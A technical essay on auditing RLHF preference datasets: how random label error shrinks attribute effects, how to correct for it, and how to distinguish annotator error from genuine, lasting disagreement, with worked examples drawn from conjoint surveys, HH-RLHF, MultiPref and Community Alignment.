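The closest test of the flip model comes from political science. In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between two profiles, such as two candidates for office, and the researchers set each profile's attributes at random. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents. People who saw an identical choice twice, moments apart, picked the same profile only about 75 percent of the time.

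The project mainly replicated eight published studies, on subjects including housing developments, climate agreements and immigration. The new data reproduced the original attribute effects closely, with a median correlation of 0.9. Respondents answered five questions and then saw the first one again with the two profiles in swapped positions. They chose the same profile both times in 73.0 to 80.7 percent of cases, depending on the study. Memory does not seem to have raised this consistency, since none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

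At 75 percent consistency, the flip rate is about 0.15. If preference annotators make random errors at that rate, two people with identical preferences will agree on only 75 percent of pairs, which is already the top of the usual range for preference data.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of this inconsistency. The eight consistency figures exclude everyone who failed an attention check. Clayton and colleagues also gave respondents a conjoint task and ordinary survey questions on similar subjects, then repeated the survey about a week later. Answers to the ordinary questions matched 87 to 97 percent of the time, while conjoint choices matched 79.5 percent of the time. The difference probably comes from having to weigh several attributes against each other, which annotators also have to do when they compare two chatbot responses.

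The flip model also assumes that the flip rate is the same whatever the options are. To check, the researchers measured consistency separately for 48 combinations of news headlines and sources, in two samples of respondents. Combinations with consistent responses in one sample were not reliably consistent in the other (correlation 0.23, not distinguishable from zero). When they grouped respondents by personal characteristics instead, the correlation between samples was 0.85. Younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent.

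I doubt that the first point holds as closely for preference data. In Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on closely matched summaries and about 80 percent of the time on easier pairs. Under the flip model, these rates imply shrinkage factors of 0.55 and 0.77. An attribute that varies mainly between closely matched responses would therefore look weaker than one that separates good responses from bad, even if annotators cared about both equally.

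### Correcting for the flip rate

Once the flip rate is known, the correction is a single division:

$$\text{corrected effect} = \frac{\text{recorded effect}}{1 - 2e}$$

Correcting a single effect for random error always moves the estimate further from zero. The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for the effect, because the margin of error grows in at least the same proportion. An auditor who couldn't distinguish the effect from zero before the correction still can't. In simulations by Clayton and colleagues, corrected estimates were nearly always closer to the truth than uncorrected ones, except when the true effect was close to zero and the flip rate was unusually high.

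Correcting for random error can enlarge, shrink or reverse a difference between groups, because each group has its own flip rate. Suppose the recorded effect of an attribute is 8 points in one group and 7 in another. If random error multiplied the first group's true effect by 0.8 and the second's by 0.6, the true effects are 10 and 11.7, so the second group cares more about the attribute. Across 4,422 subgroup comparisons in the eight replications, the correction enlarged about 82 percent of differences, shrank 12 percent and reversed 5 percent.

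Some of these changes affect published conclusions. One study found that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the neighbourhoods they preferred, but after correction Democrats were about four points more opposed to the richest ones. Another found that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, and correction reversed this difference. In a third, men and women differed by four points over immigrants who had previously entered without authorisation. Correction reduced that difference to half a point, which is no longer statistically significant.

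Correcting an existing dataset requires an estimate of the flip rate. For surveys without repeated questions, Clayton and colleagues compare a respondent's answers to different questions, plot agreement against the number of attributes in which the questions differ, and extend the line to zero differences. The resulting estimate came close to the directly measured consistency in all eight studies. The method would be hard to apply to preference pairs because free text has no fixed list of attributes to count. Agreement between annotators is usually used instead, but if some annotators really want different things, the estimated flip rate is too high and the correction is too large.

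Researchers also disagree about what the correction recovers. In a supplement, Clayton and colleagues consider random utility, the theory that the value a person places on each option fluctuates from moment to moment and that the person picks whichever option they value most at the time. Under that theory, nobody has made a mistake and researchers should not correct the figures. Clayton and colleagues reject the theory, mainly because people in experiments violate the related axioms of expected utility, most often when the stakes are low and the choices are hard.

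The disagreement matters here because the Bradley-Terry formula is usually read as a random-utility model. A developer who uses it treats a 73 percent win rate as the strength of the preference, while an auditor who applies the correction assumes that random error has made the preference look weaker than it is. The reward model learns the uncorrected effect in either case, because that is what the labels contain. The correction therefore helps an auditor estimate what annotators wanted, but isn't needed to predict the reward model's behaviour.

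### When an audit finds nothing

When an audit finds no effect, annotators may be indifferent to the feature being tested, or the audit may have had too little data to detect a preference amid the noise. *Preference learning in shades of gray* audited HH-RLHF and found that chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same length and refusal rate. It concluded that refusal is not a strong factor in human preference.

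Lack of data is a poor explanation for this, because at 63 percent agreement HH-RLHF is large enough to reveal a 3-point effect in any attribute that differs in at least 5 percent of pairs. Random error also shrinks differences in average length by the usual factor of about two. Without it, the 16-character gap between chosen and rejected responses would be about 31 characters, or 3 percent of a typical response.

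The gap in average length between chosen and rejected responses is a poor measure of preference. In most pairs the two responses were almost equally long, so the gap would have been small even if annotators strongly preferred longer responses. If the responses in every pair differed by 100 characters, a 16-character gap would mean that annotators chose the longer one 58 percent of the time. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.245 would raise that to about 66 percent.

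The matching refusal rates can also conceal preferences that partly offset each other. In the same dataset, Movva and colleagues found that responses had a win rate 14 points lower when they deflected or expressed uncertainty instead of answering, and also when they went along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing. Deflection differed in 23 percent of pairs and going along with such requests in 9 percent. If a refusal detector counted deflections and outright refusals alike, the first preference would lower the refusal rate of chosen responses by 3.2 points relative to rejected ones, and the second would raise it by 1.3, leaving a net gap of about 2 points.

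To show indifference, an auditor has to decide beforehand how small an effect would count as negligible. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), comparing two labelling methods in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, note that an interval that includes zero does not establish equivalence if nobody has set such a margin. Suppose that 10,000 pairs differ in politeness and the politer response wins 50.2 percent of them. The 95 percent interval runs from 49.2 to 51.2 percent. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.245 widens it to about 48.5 to 52.3 percent, which rules out a 3-point preference for politeness but not a 2-point one.

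### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

In MultiPref, the experts' labels show weaker attribute effects than the labels from non-experts or the AI annotator, GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts, and GPT-4-Turbo even simpler ones. But more noise in the experts' labels would also weaken the effects. The table gives strength for the five traits on which the annotators differed most, averaged over the two sets of labels for each human group.

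| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo | Experts ÷ non-experts | Non-experts ÷ GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| More structured formatting | 0.225 | 0.255 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| More formal language | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| More concise | −0.265 | −0.315 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| More bold and italics | 0.155 | 0.165 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

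If experts had the same preferences as non-experts but made more errors, every trait's effect would shrink by the same factor. The ratios of experts to non-experts roughly fit that pattern, and rounding and sampling error could explain the variation. The ratios in the last column vary much more, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. This evidence is weak because the traits overlap (concise is roughly the opposite of verbose), and because experts who paid a little less attention to style in general would also produce similar ratios across traits.

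Agreement within each group would be a better test. Let a be the share of pairs on which two annotators from the same group agree. For noise to explain a ratio of 0.84, 2a − 1 for experts has to be 0.84², or 0.71, times its value for non-experts. If two non-experts agree on 70 percent of pairs, two experts should agree on only about 64 percent. If experts agree with each other at least as often as non-experts do, noise can't be the reason, and the experts must be weighing something other than these traits. Lower agreement among experts would be harder to interpret, because they might also differ more in what they value. An auditor can calculate both agreement rates from MultiPref's individual labels.

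Findeis and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that the two sets of expert labels give strengths within 0.02 of each other. This agreement shows that the averages are stable, but not that the labels are accurate, because two large sets of labels with the same flip rate will give nearly the same strengths even if that rate is very high.

The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo could reverse. If non-experts agree 70 percent of the time and error causes all their disagreement, their corrected strength for verbosity is 0.37/0.63, or 0.59. If GPT-4-Turbo made almost no random errors, its 0.38 would need little correction and would be the weaker preference. Repeatable labels can still be inaccurate, however. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study of two AI judges in commercial use whose verdicts had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 despite a severe bias towards responses in a particular position.

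### What prediction reveals about the noise

Some of the choices that an audit's attributes fail to explain are systematic rather than random. The features that Movva and colleagues found predicted labels with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. The AUC is the probability that a model rates response A higher in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. No model can predict random reversals in labels it has never seen, so the difference must come from something systematic that the features miss. That difference is about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which would score 0.5.

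How much of the rest is noise depends on the flip rate, e. Under the flip model, a model that predicted the true preference for every pair would have an AUC of 1 − e, which is 0.755 at 63 percent agreement and 0.854 at 75 percent. An AUC of 0.766 is therefore not enough to tell whether a reward model is about as good as possible or well short of it.

Prediction accuracy puts an upper limit on the flip rate e, because no model can match the labels more often than 1 − e. On HH-RLHF, the best text-only model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* picked the chosen response 72 percent of the time, so e is at most 0.28. Adding four measurements (length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt) raised accuracy to 83 percent, which would lower the limit to 0.17 and imply agreement of at least 72 percent, well above the 63 percent that Anthropic measured. The 63 percent sample may have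 been unrepresentative, as Bai and colleagues suspected, or the researchers and crowdworkers may have had different preferences. The 83 percent is also surprisingly high, given how little the average length and refusal rate differ between chosen and rejected responses, so I would not put much weight on the 0.17 limit.

Some of what an audit misses may be preferences that people share but cannot easily put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including short stories, news articles, patents and academic papers. They used several automated methods to search for stated criteria that predicted the judgements, and estimated how much the criteria they had missed would add. They then trained a language model directly on the texts and judgements.

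The trained model did better in every field. Stated criteria could account for at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in fields such as law and journalism, but as little as 61 percent in some tasks from the fields where preferences were hardest to put into words, which included peer review and creative writing. The preferences came mostly from public decisions, such as prizes, acceptances and votes, which may be more considered than an annotator's choice between two chatbot responses. Still, the results suggest that a list of describable attributes would miss some shared preferences even if the labels had no errors.

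### What a larger dataset can fix

Preference datasets are large enough that random errors rarely hide the direction of a common effect. If half the pairs in HH-RLHF differ in an attribute with a true win rate of 53 percent, and label errors reduce the recorded rate to 51.5 percent, the recorded rate is still about nine standard errors from an even split. A developer who only wants to know whether the chatbot will drift towards longer answers can ignore the flip rate.

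More data does not correct the measured size of the effect. With ten million pairs, the recorded win rate would still be 51.5 percent, with a smaller margin of error around that wrong number. Extra data helps with rare attributes in principle, but most projects cannot afford the 210,000 pairs calculated above.

More data also doesn't help with errors that lean in one direction. Suppose annotators are indifferent to length but skim a fifth of the pairs, and when they skim they pick the longer response 65 percent of the time because it looks more thorough. The longer response will then win 53 percent of all labels. This is the same 3-point effect as before, but it doesn't reflect a considered preference. Annotators who become more permissive over a long session would distort effects on safety in a similar way.

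Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) give an example from AI annotators in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a person's preferences to a language model and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotels. They also asked what change in price would make the person indifferent between two offers. The answers to both kinds of question should fit a single set of values, but across six models they often did not. The inconsistencies remained after averaging repeated answers, because averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from one answer to the next.

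### Errors in the attribute labels

So far the attributes themselves have been free of error, but in practice an AI annotator usually decides which response is more verbose or more accurate. If it picks the wrong response with probability f, independently of what people prefer, the effect shrinks a second time:

$$\text{recorded effect} = (1 - 2e)(1 - 2f) \times \text{true effect}$$

In the check by Findeis and colleagues, the AI annotator matched the researchers' marks 89 percent of the time for structured formatting and 64 percent for factual correctness. If the researchers' marks were right, the second factor is 0.78 for formatting and 0.28 for correctness. At 63 percent agreement on the preference labels, a true 3-point effect would appear as 1.2 points for formatting and 0.4 for correctness. Detecting the 0.4-point effect would take about 107,000 pairs. An audit can therefore rank formatting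 above correctness simply because formatting is easier to detect.

Requiring three runs of the same AI annotator to agree raised its match with the researchers on factual correctness from 64 to 78 percent, and the same procedure with a different model, GPT-5-mini, reached 96 percent. The researchers used the cheaper single run for their main experiments. The choice of annotator can also greatly change the result for one trait and barely change it for another. In a comparison of GPT-5.1-Chat with GPT-4o, casual language had a strength of 0.03 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the annotator and 0.63 when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. Both annotators still ranked ten models in similar orders on most traits.

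In *JudgeProfile*, a larger study, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses on 87 attributes. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they still agreed 91.5 percent of the time on which was more harmful, but only 64.2 percent on which was more factually accurate. These figures leave out judgements that changed when the responses swapped places, so the full set was probably less reliable.

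AI annotators' errors can also be one-sided. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model mark the attributes of 200 prompts and compared its marks with the most common answer among six people. Among the prompts where a comparison was possible, the model marked 73 as requests for step-by-step instructions, 43 of them wrongly, and missed no real requests. If annotators favoured refusals only on real requests for instructions, an audit using these marks would find an effect about 40 percent of its true size, assuming that pairs were spread evenly over the prompts. The model also produced no usable marks for eight prompts, all of them among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where a safety audit most needs data.

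Errors that correlate with another attribute are worse than random errors because they can make a nonexistent effect appear. Suppose human annotators care only about length and prefer the longer response in 60 percent of pairs, while an AI annotator marks the longer response as more accurate in 70 percent of pairs, regardless of the facts. The response marked as more accurate will be preferred in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent, of pairs. An auditor would wrongly report that the human annotators prefer accuracy. Controlling for length would remove the false effect, but the auditor would do this only if they suspected that length was the cause.

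People may be fairly reliable at judging individual attributes. In a small study by Cao and colleagues, seven people compared 23 pairs of responses, nearly all chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them. They agreed 92.3 percent of the time about individual attributes but only 62.1 percent of the time about which response was better. The raters may have seen the same differences but cared about them to different degrees. Misreading the responses does not obviously explain the gap, though the sample is too small to support much.

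## Real differences between annotators, and how to tell them from error

Two annotators can notice the same differences between two responses and still choose differently because one cares more about accuracy and the other about brevity. If both would choose the same way again next week, neither has made a mistake. Real, lasting differences in judgement like this are called heterogeneity. They are distinct from random error, where a label departs from the annotator's own judgement.

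Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, make a similar distinction. They count a label as an error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce such errors. Disagreement that comes from an ambiguous task or a subjective question would remain even if everyone were careful.

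The meaning of an attribute effect depends on why annotators disagree. Random error makes a shared preference look weaker than it is. If annotators want different things, there may be no shared preference behind the effect.

### Why annotators split on a pair

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree. They read 100 randomly chosen pairs with more than slight disagreement from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes.

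| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
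| Refusals | One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one ambiguous prompt, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response introduced itself as a server and listed its strengths, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. In an example of verbosity, two answers to a question about whether gold or silver necklaces make better gifts were 356 and 53 words long.

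Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures that error explains little of the disagreement, and Xu and colleagues cite them as showing that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error. But the "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or judged less severely than others. The table has no category for annotators' own mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or stopping reading halfway.

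The researchers also inferred the causes from the text of the pairs, without explanations from the annotators. Even if an annotator had misclicked on the necklace question, a reader looking for a cause would have seen that one response had 356 words and the other had 53, and attributed the disagreement to verbosity. Applying the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed would provide a useful baseline, since many of those pairs must also differ in length.

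Three of the researchers checked the categories by independently coding 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively. The researchers therefore often differed on why annotators had disagreed, even though they had built the categories together. The larger percentages in the table also have margins of error of roughly 10 to 14 points, because the samples contained only 50 to 100 pairs.

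The number of diverging pairs is weak evidence of real differences between annotators, because error alone can produce many such pairs, especially with several annotators per pair. Pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses are fewer but better evidence, because someone guessing between two responses that seem equally good would seldom mark one as much better.

### Two populations with the same labels

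Even an auditor who has every recorded label may be unable to tell error from real differences in preference. Suppose annotators compare responses that differ only in whether they use a list or prose. In population A, everyone prefers lists but chooses prose by mistake 40 percent of the time. In population B, nobody makes mistakes, but 60 percent of people always prefer lists and 40 percent always prefer prose. If each person labels one pair, both populations will favor lists in 60 percent of labels on average.

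| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer lists | 100% | 60% |
| Labels in favour of lists | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between two people | 52% | 52% |
| Share preferring lists after the flip correction | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement of one person with themselves | 52% | 100% |

Suppose annotators choose a list over prose 60 percent of the time in two populations. In population A, everyone prefers lists, but each annotator independently picks the wrong answer 40 percent of the time. In population B, 60 percent of people prefer lists, the rest prefer prose, and nobody makes mistakes. Two people agree if both choose the list or both choose prose, so the agreement rate is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in both populations. An auditor who attributes all the disagreement to mistakes will estimate a flip rate of 40 percent and correct the lists' win rate from 60 percent to 100 percent.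 That correction is right for A but badly wrong for B, where two in five people prefer prose.

Other numbers would give the same result. If lists win a share w of the labels and the agreement rate is a, then 2a − 1 = (2w − 1)². The correction divides the recorded effect, w − ½, by the square root of 2a − 1. When lists win more than half the time, that square root is 2w − 1, so the corrected effect is always ½, meaning unanimous support. In a real dataset, auditors calculate agreement over many kinds of pairs, so the correction will be less extreme, but it still treats lasting differences between annotators as errors.

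One way to tell A from B, shown in the last row of the table, is to give people the same pair again. Another is to give each person many different pairs and record who labeled what. With ten pairs each, people in A would choose lists about six times on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 would choose them every time. In B, everyone would choose lists either ten times or never.

### What repeated labels and ties can establish

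In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) generalize this kind of example. They code a choice of one response as +1 and the other as −1, and define m as the average answer a person would give if asked about the same pair many times. Their measure of persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across people. It is zero in population A, where everyone has an m of 0.2, and 0.96 in population B, where m is either 1 or −1.

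The variance can be calculated from two disagreement rates:

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Two labels from the same person share the same m, so their expected product is the average of m². For two different people, the expected product is the square of the average m. The difference is the variance of m, and half of that variance is the gap between the rates of disagreement across people and within one person. In population A both rates are 48 percent, so the gap is zero. In population B different people disagree 48 percent of the time, but the same person never gives two different labels, so the gap is 48 percentage points.

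The formula also holds for averages over many pairs, so an auditor could use it on a whole dataset. Suppose annotators repeat their own choices 75 percent of the time, as respondents did in the conjoint surveys, and two annotators agree with each other on 63 percent of pairs. They disagree with each other on 37 percent of pairs and with themselves on 25 percent, so lasting differences account for 12 of the 37 points. If they agreed on 73 percent of pairs instead, lasting differences would account for only 2 of the 27 points of disagreement, and the rest would be inconsistency within individuals.

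Measuring this would take only 2,000 labels. If one person labels each of 500 pairs twice, and two people label each of another 500 once, the gap between the two agreement rates will have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a gap of 12 points, but not one of 2.

A third explanation is that annotators had no preference but were forced to choose. In the example, where labels favour lists 60 to 40, as many as 80 percent of annotators could be indifferent. The other 20 percent would all choose lists, as would half of the indifferent ones by chance. Repeats can't distinguish indifferent annotators from careless ones, since both answer inconsistently. Letting annotators record a tie does distinguish them, so an auditor needs both repeats and a tie option.

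Saravanan and colleagues assume that indifferent annotators choose as if tossing a fair coin each time. Someone who finds two responses equally good but always picks the longer one will answer consistently, and the formula will count that habit as a lasting preference. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it has the same effect.

They tested the method on simulated data in which the right response to disagreement was to average out noise, to personalise the chatbot, or to ask for more information. A rule using single labels chose the right response little more often than chance, while one that also used repeats and recorded ties was usually correct. The simulations confirm the mathematics but do not show how much of the disagreement in real preference data is persistent.

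### Identifying hidden groups of annotators

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that comparisons without repeats or identifiers can be insufficient to find groups of like-minded annotators, even with infinitely many annotators. They assume that each person scores a response by adding up its attributes, multiplied by personal weights β, and that the score difference between two responses determines the probability of choosing one, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

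The proof takes one line. If half the annotators have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β, then for any pair with a score difference of d,

$$0.5\,\sigma(d) + 0.5\,\sigma(-d) = 0.5$$

Every comparison comes out even, whatever β is. The labels would look the same if nobody cared about anything.

The problem also arises when the opposing groups differ in size, because people with opposite weights cancel and comparisons between two responses reveal only the larger group's surplus. If 60 percent of annotators have weights β and 40 percent have −β, the labels on every pair will match those from a population where 20 percent have weights β and 80 percent are indifferent.

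Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish divided annotators from indifferent ones. Suppose a heavily formatted response, a lightly formatted one and a plain one have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for half the annotators, and 0, 2 and 4 for the rest. In two-way comparisons, each response wins half the time. In a three-way choice, the heavily formatted and plain responses each win 44 percent of the time and the lightly formatted one wins 12 percent, because it is hardly anyone's favourite. Indifferent annotators would choose each response a third of the time.

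The general theorem comes from econometrics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices of this kind determine the whole distribution of people's weights, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to preference data. It needs at least three options per choice and several other conditions:

- Scores are weighted sums of known attributes, and choices follow the logistic formula.
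- The attributes vary freely over some range that includes zero for every option.
- The weights people hold are unrelated to the responses they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) to determine it. Normal distributions satisfy this.

Three options may not be enough to tell groups apart without the condition that scores depend on known attributes. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) allows each group to give every response any score. Its non-identifiability theorem shows that, with two or more groups, some mixtures cannot be told apart even when people rank three responses.

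Such impossibility results can also sound worse than they are. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, where the data always determine the groups, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that have zero probability of arising in a randomly chosen population. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two-way comparisons generically identify a mixture of exactly two groups. Perfectly opposed groups are among the exceptions. Real groups are unlikely to be perfectly opposed, but groups that come close are still very hard to find with limited data, and an auditor seldom knows that there are exactly two.

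Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice, and an algorithm sorted the annotators into groups and trained a model for each group. The models for the opposed personalities predicted choices with 51.5 and 55.0 percent accuracy when annotators chose between two options, and both reached 58.4 percent when there were three. Models trained using the annotators' known personalities reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent, so the third option closed only a small part of the gap. It also slightly lowered accuracy for the remaining personality, from 65.1 to 63.4 percent.

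The alternative is to collect many varied comparisons from each person, which can determine that person's weights directly. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of attributes that might matter. An auditor interested in a few attributes can collect enough, but a reward model responds to thousands of features.

Some datasets contain comparisons of more than two responses, such as the rankings for InstructGPT and the four-way choices in Community Alignment. If a developer releases such data as separate pairs, with no record of which pairs came from the same comparison, users lose information that could have revealed groups of annotators with opposed preferences.

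### What a pooled average measures

Most audits and reward models pool everyone's labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but is missing from the data, including differences between annotators. It shows that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same holds for direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

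Borda count can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 percent of annotators like a list best, then prose, then a one-line answer. The other 40 percent like prose best, then the one-line answer, then the list. With equal numbers of each comparison, the list beats each alternative 60 percent of the time, so its score is 60. Prose beats the list 40 percent of the time and the one-line answer every time, so its score averages 70. A reward model trained on these labels will favour prose, although 60 percent of annotators prefer the list. If the dataset contained no one-line answers, the model would favour the list, so its ranking of lists and prose depends on which other responses the developer included.

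*The Sign Estimator* points out that pooling also gives strong preferences too little weight and weak ones too much. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, increasing a score gap from 1 to 2 raises the win rate from 73 to 88 percent. Increasing it from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point, because the win rate is already close to 100 percent.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators score lists 2 points above prose, and 40 percent score prose 4 points above lists. Lists will win 88 percent of the first group's labels and 2 percent of the second group's, or 54 percent overall. Prose still has the higher average score, by 0.4 points. But lists would also win 54 percent of the time if everyone scored them 0.14 points above prose, and then lists would have the higher average. The 54 percent alone is therefore not enough to tell which has the higher average score. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally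 that, without information about the annotators, no method can rank responses by average score from pooled comparisons.

Political scientists have argued about a similar problem in conjoint surveys. They usually measure the average marginal component effect, which is how much an attribute changes a profile's chance of being chosen, averaged over respondents and over the profile's other attributes. Audits report a closely related measure, the change in win rate. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that the average marginal component effect can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is perfectly rational.

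Suppose each pair contains a list and a prose response. 60 percent of annotators choose the more accurate response, and choose the list when accuracy is equal. The other 40 percent always choose prose because they strongly dislike lists. The responses differ in accuracy in half the pairs, and in those pairs the list is as likely as the prose to be the more accurate. The majority will therefore choose the list in 75 percent of pairs, and the minority will never choose it. Lists win 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent, of all labels. An auditor would report a preference against lists, although 60 percent of annotators prefer them when accuracy is equal.

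Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) defend the average by showing that it combines the direction and intensity of people's preferences, through a generalised form of the Borda rule. They argue that a useful summary should include both. In an election, a candidate can lose more votes over an attribute that a minority intensely dislikes than they gain from one that a majority mildly likes.

Both sides are right about different questions. The 45 percent in the example correctly predicts which responses will win, and so roughly what a reward model will learn, but it is wrong as an estimate of how many annotators like lists. To estimate that share, an auditor could compare only pairs whose two responses are equally accurate, where lists win 60 percent of the time. But it is hard to find pairs of real responses that differ in just one way.

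### Reward models on divisive pairs

A reward model could give close scores to responses that divide people. To test whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One of the models predicts ratings and was trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels. Its average score gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

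They also found that a small score gap in ordinary reward models was not a useful sign that annotators had diverged strongly. Its AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made little difference.

Majority voting explains part of this, because it records a three-to-one split the same way as a unanimous choice. It can't explain why models trained on individual labels do no better. A likely reason is that a single score has to represent both how good a response is and how much people disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues trained models that instead predict a mean and a variance for each response. These models identified divisive pairs somewhat better, scoring 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' choices about as well as the earlier models. Those scores are still too low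 for such a model to reliably replace collecting several labels per pair.

In MultiPref, the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner about as often when annotators diverged (73.8 percent of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1 percent). When one response in a diverging pair refused a request and the other complied, the judge usually favoured the one that complied.

### Differences that cancel

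If half the annotators prefer lists and half prefer prose, with equal strength, lists will win 50 percent of the time and the attribute effect will be zero, even with ten million pairs. Random error, by contrast, shrinks a shared preference but doesn't eliminate it, so a larger dataset can still detect it. Correcting for the flip rate doesn't help with divided preferences either, because the correction divides the measured effect, which is already zero.

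An auditor who finds a precise zero has therefore ruled out a shared preference, but not strong preferences that offset each other. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether a chatbot should use lists. Either choice is fine if nobody cares, but if everyone cares and they are evenly divided, any fixed policy will annoy half the users, while a setting that lets them choose would please nearly all of them.

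Collecting many labels from each annotator can show whether annotators are indifferent or divided. Suppose each annotator labels 20 pairs in which only one response uses a list. If all the annotators are indifferent, the share of lists each one chooses will vary by chance around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If half always choose the list and half never do, the standard deviation will be 50 points.

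Preferences can also cancel out across prompts, since the same person may want a list for a recipe and prose for a condolence letter. This is easier to deal with because the prompt is in the dataset, so an auditor can estimate the effect separately for each kind of request.

### Annotator-specific effects in Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues measured such differences in Community Alignment, which records who gave each label and has enough labels from many annotators to study them individually. They extended their regression so that each annotator has a separate coefficient for an attribute:

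$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

Here z is the attribute and ℓ is the difference in length, as before. Annotator a's coefficient, or slope, is β_a, the average slope is β, and the standard deviation of the slopes across annotators is τ. Saravanan and colleagues use τ for a variance on a different scale, so the two are not comparable. Movva and colleagues fitted a regression for each annotator, then estimated how much the slopes vary beyond what chance would produce with so few labels per person.

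| Attribute | Average slope | Spread (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Direct, practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |
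| No discussion of food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Annotators disagree far more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other attribute. On average they prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent prefer paragraphs. An audit that pooled the same data across annotators would show a large effect in favour of lists but would not show this minority.

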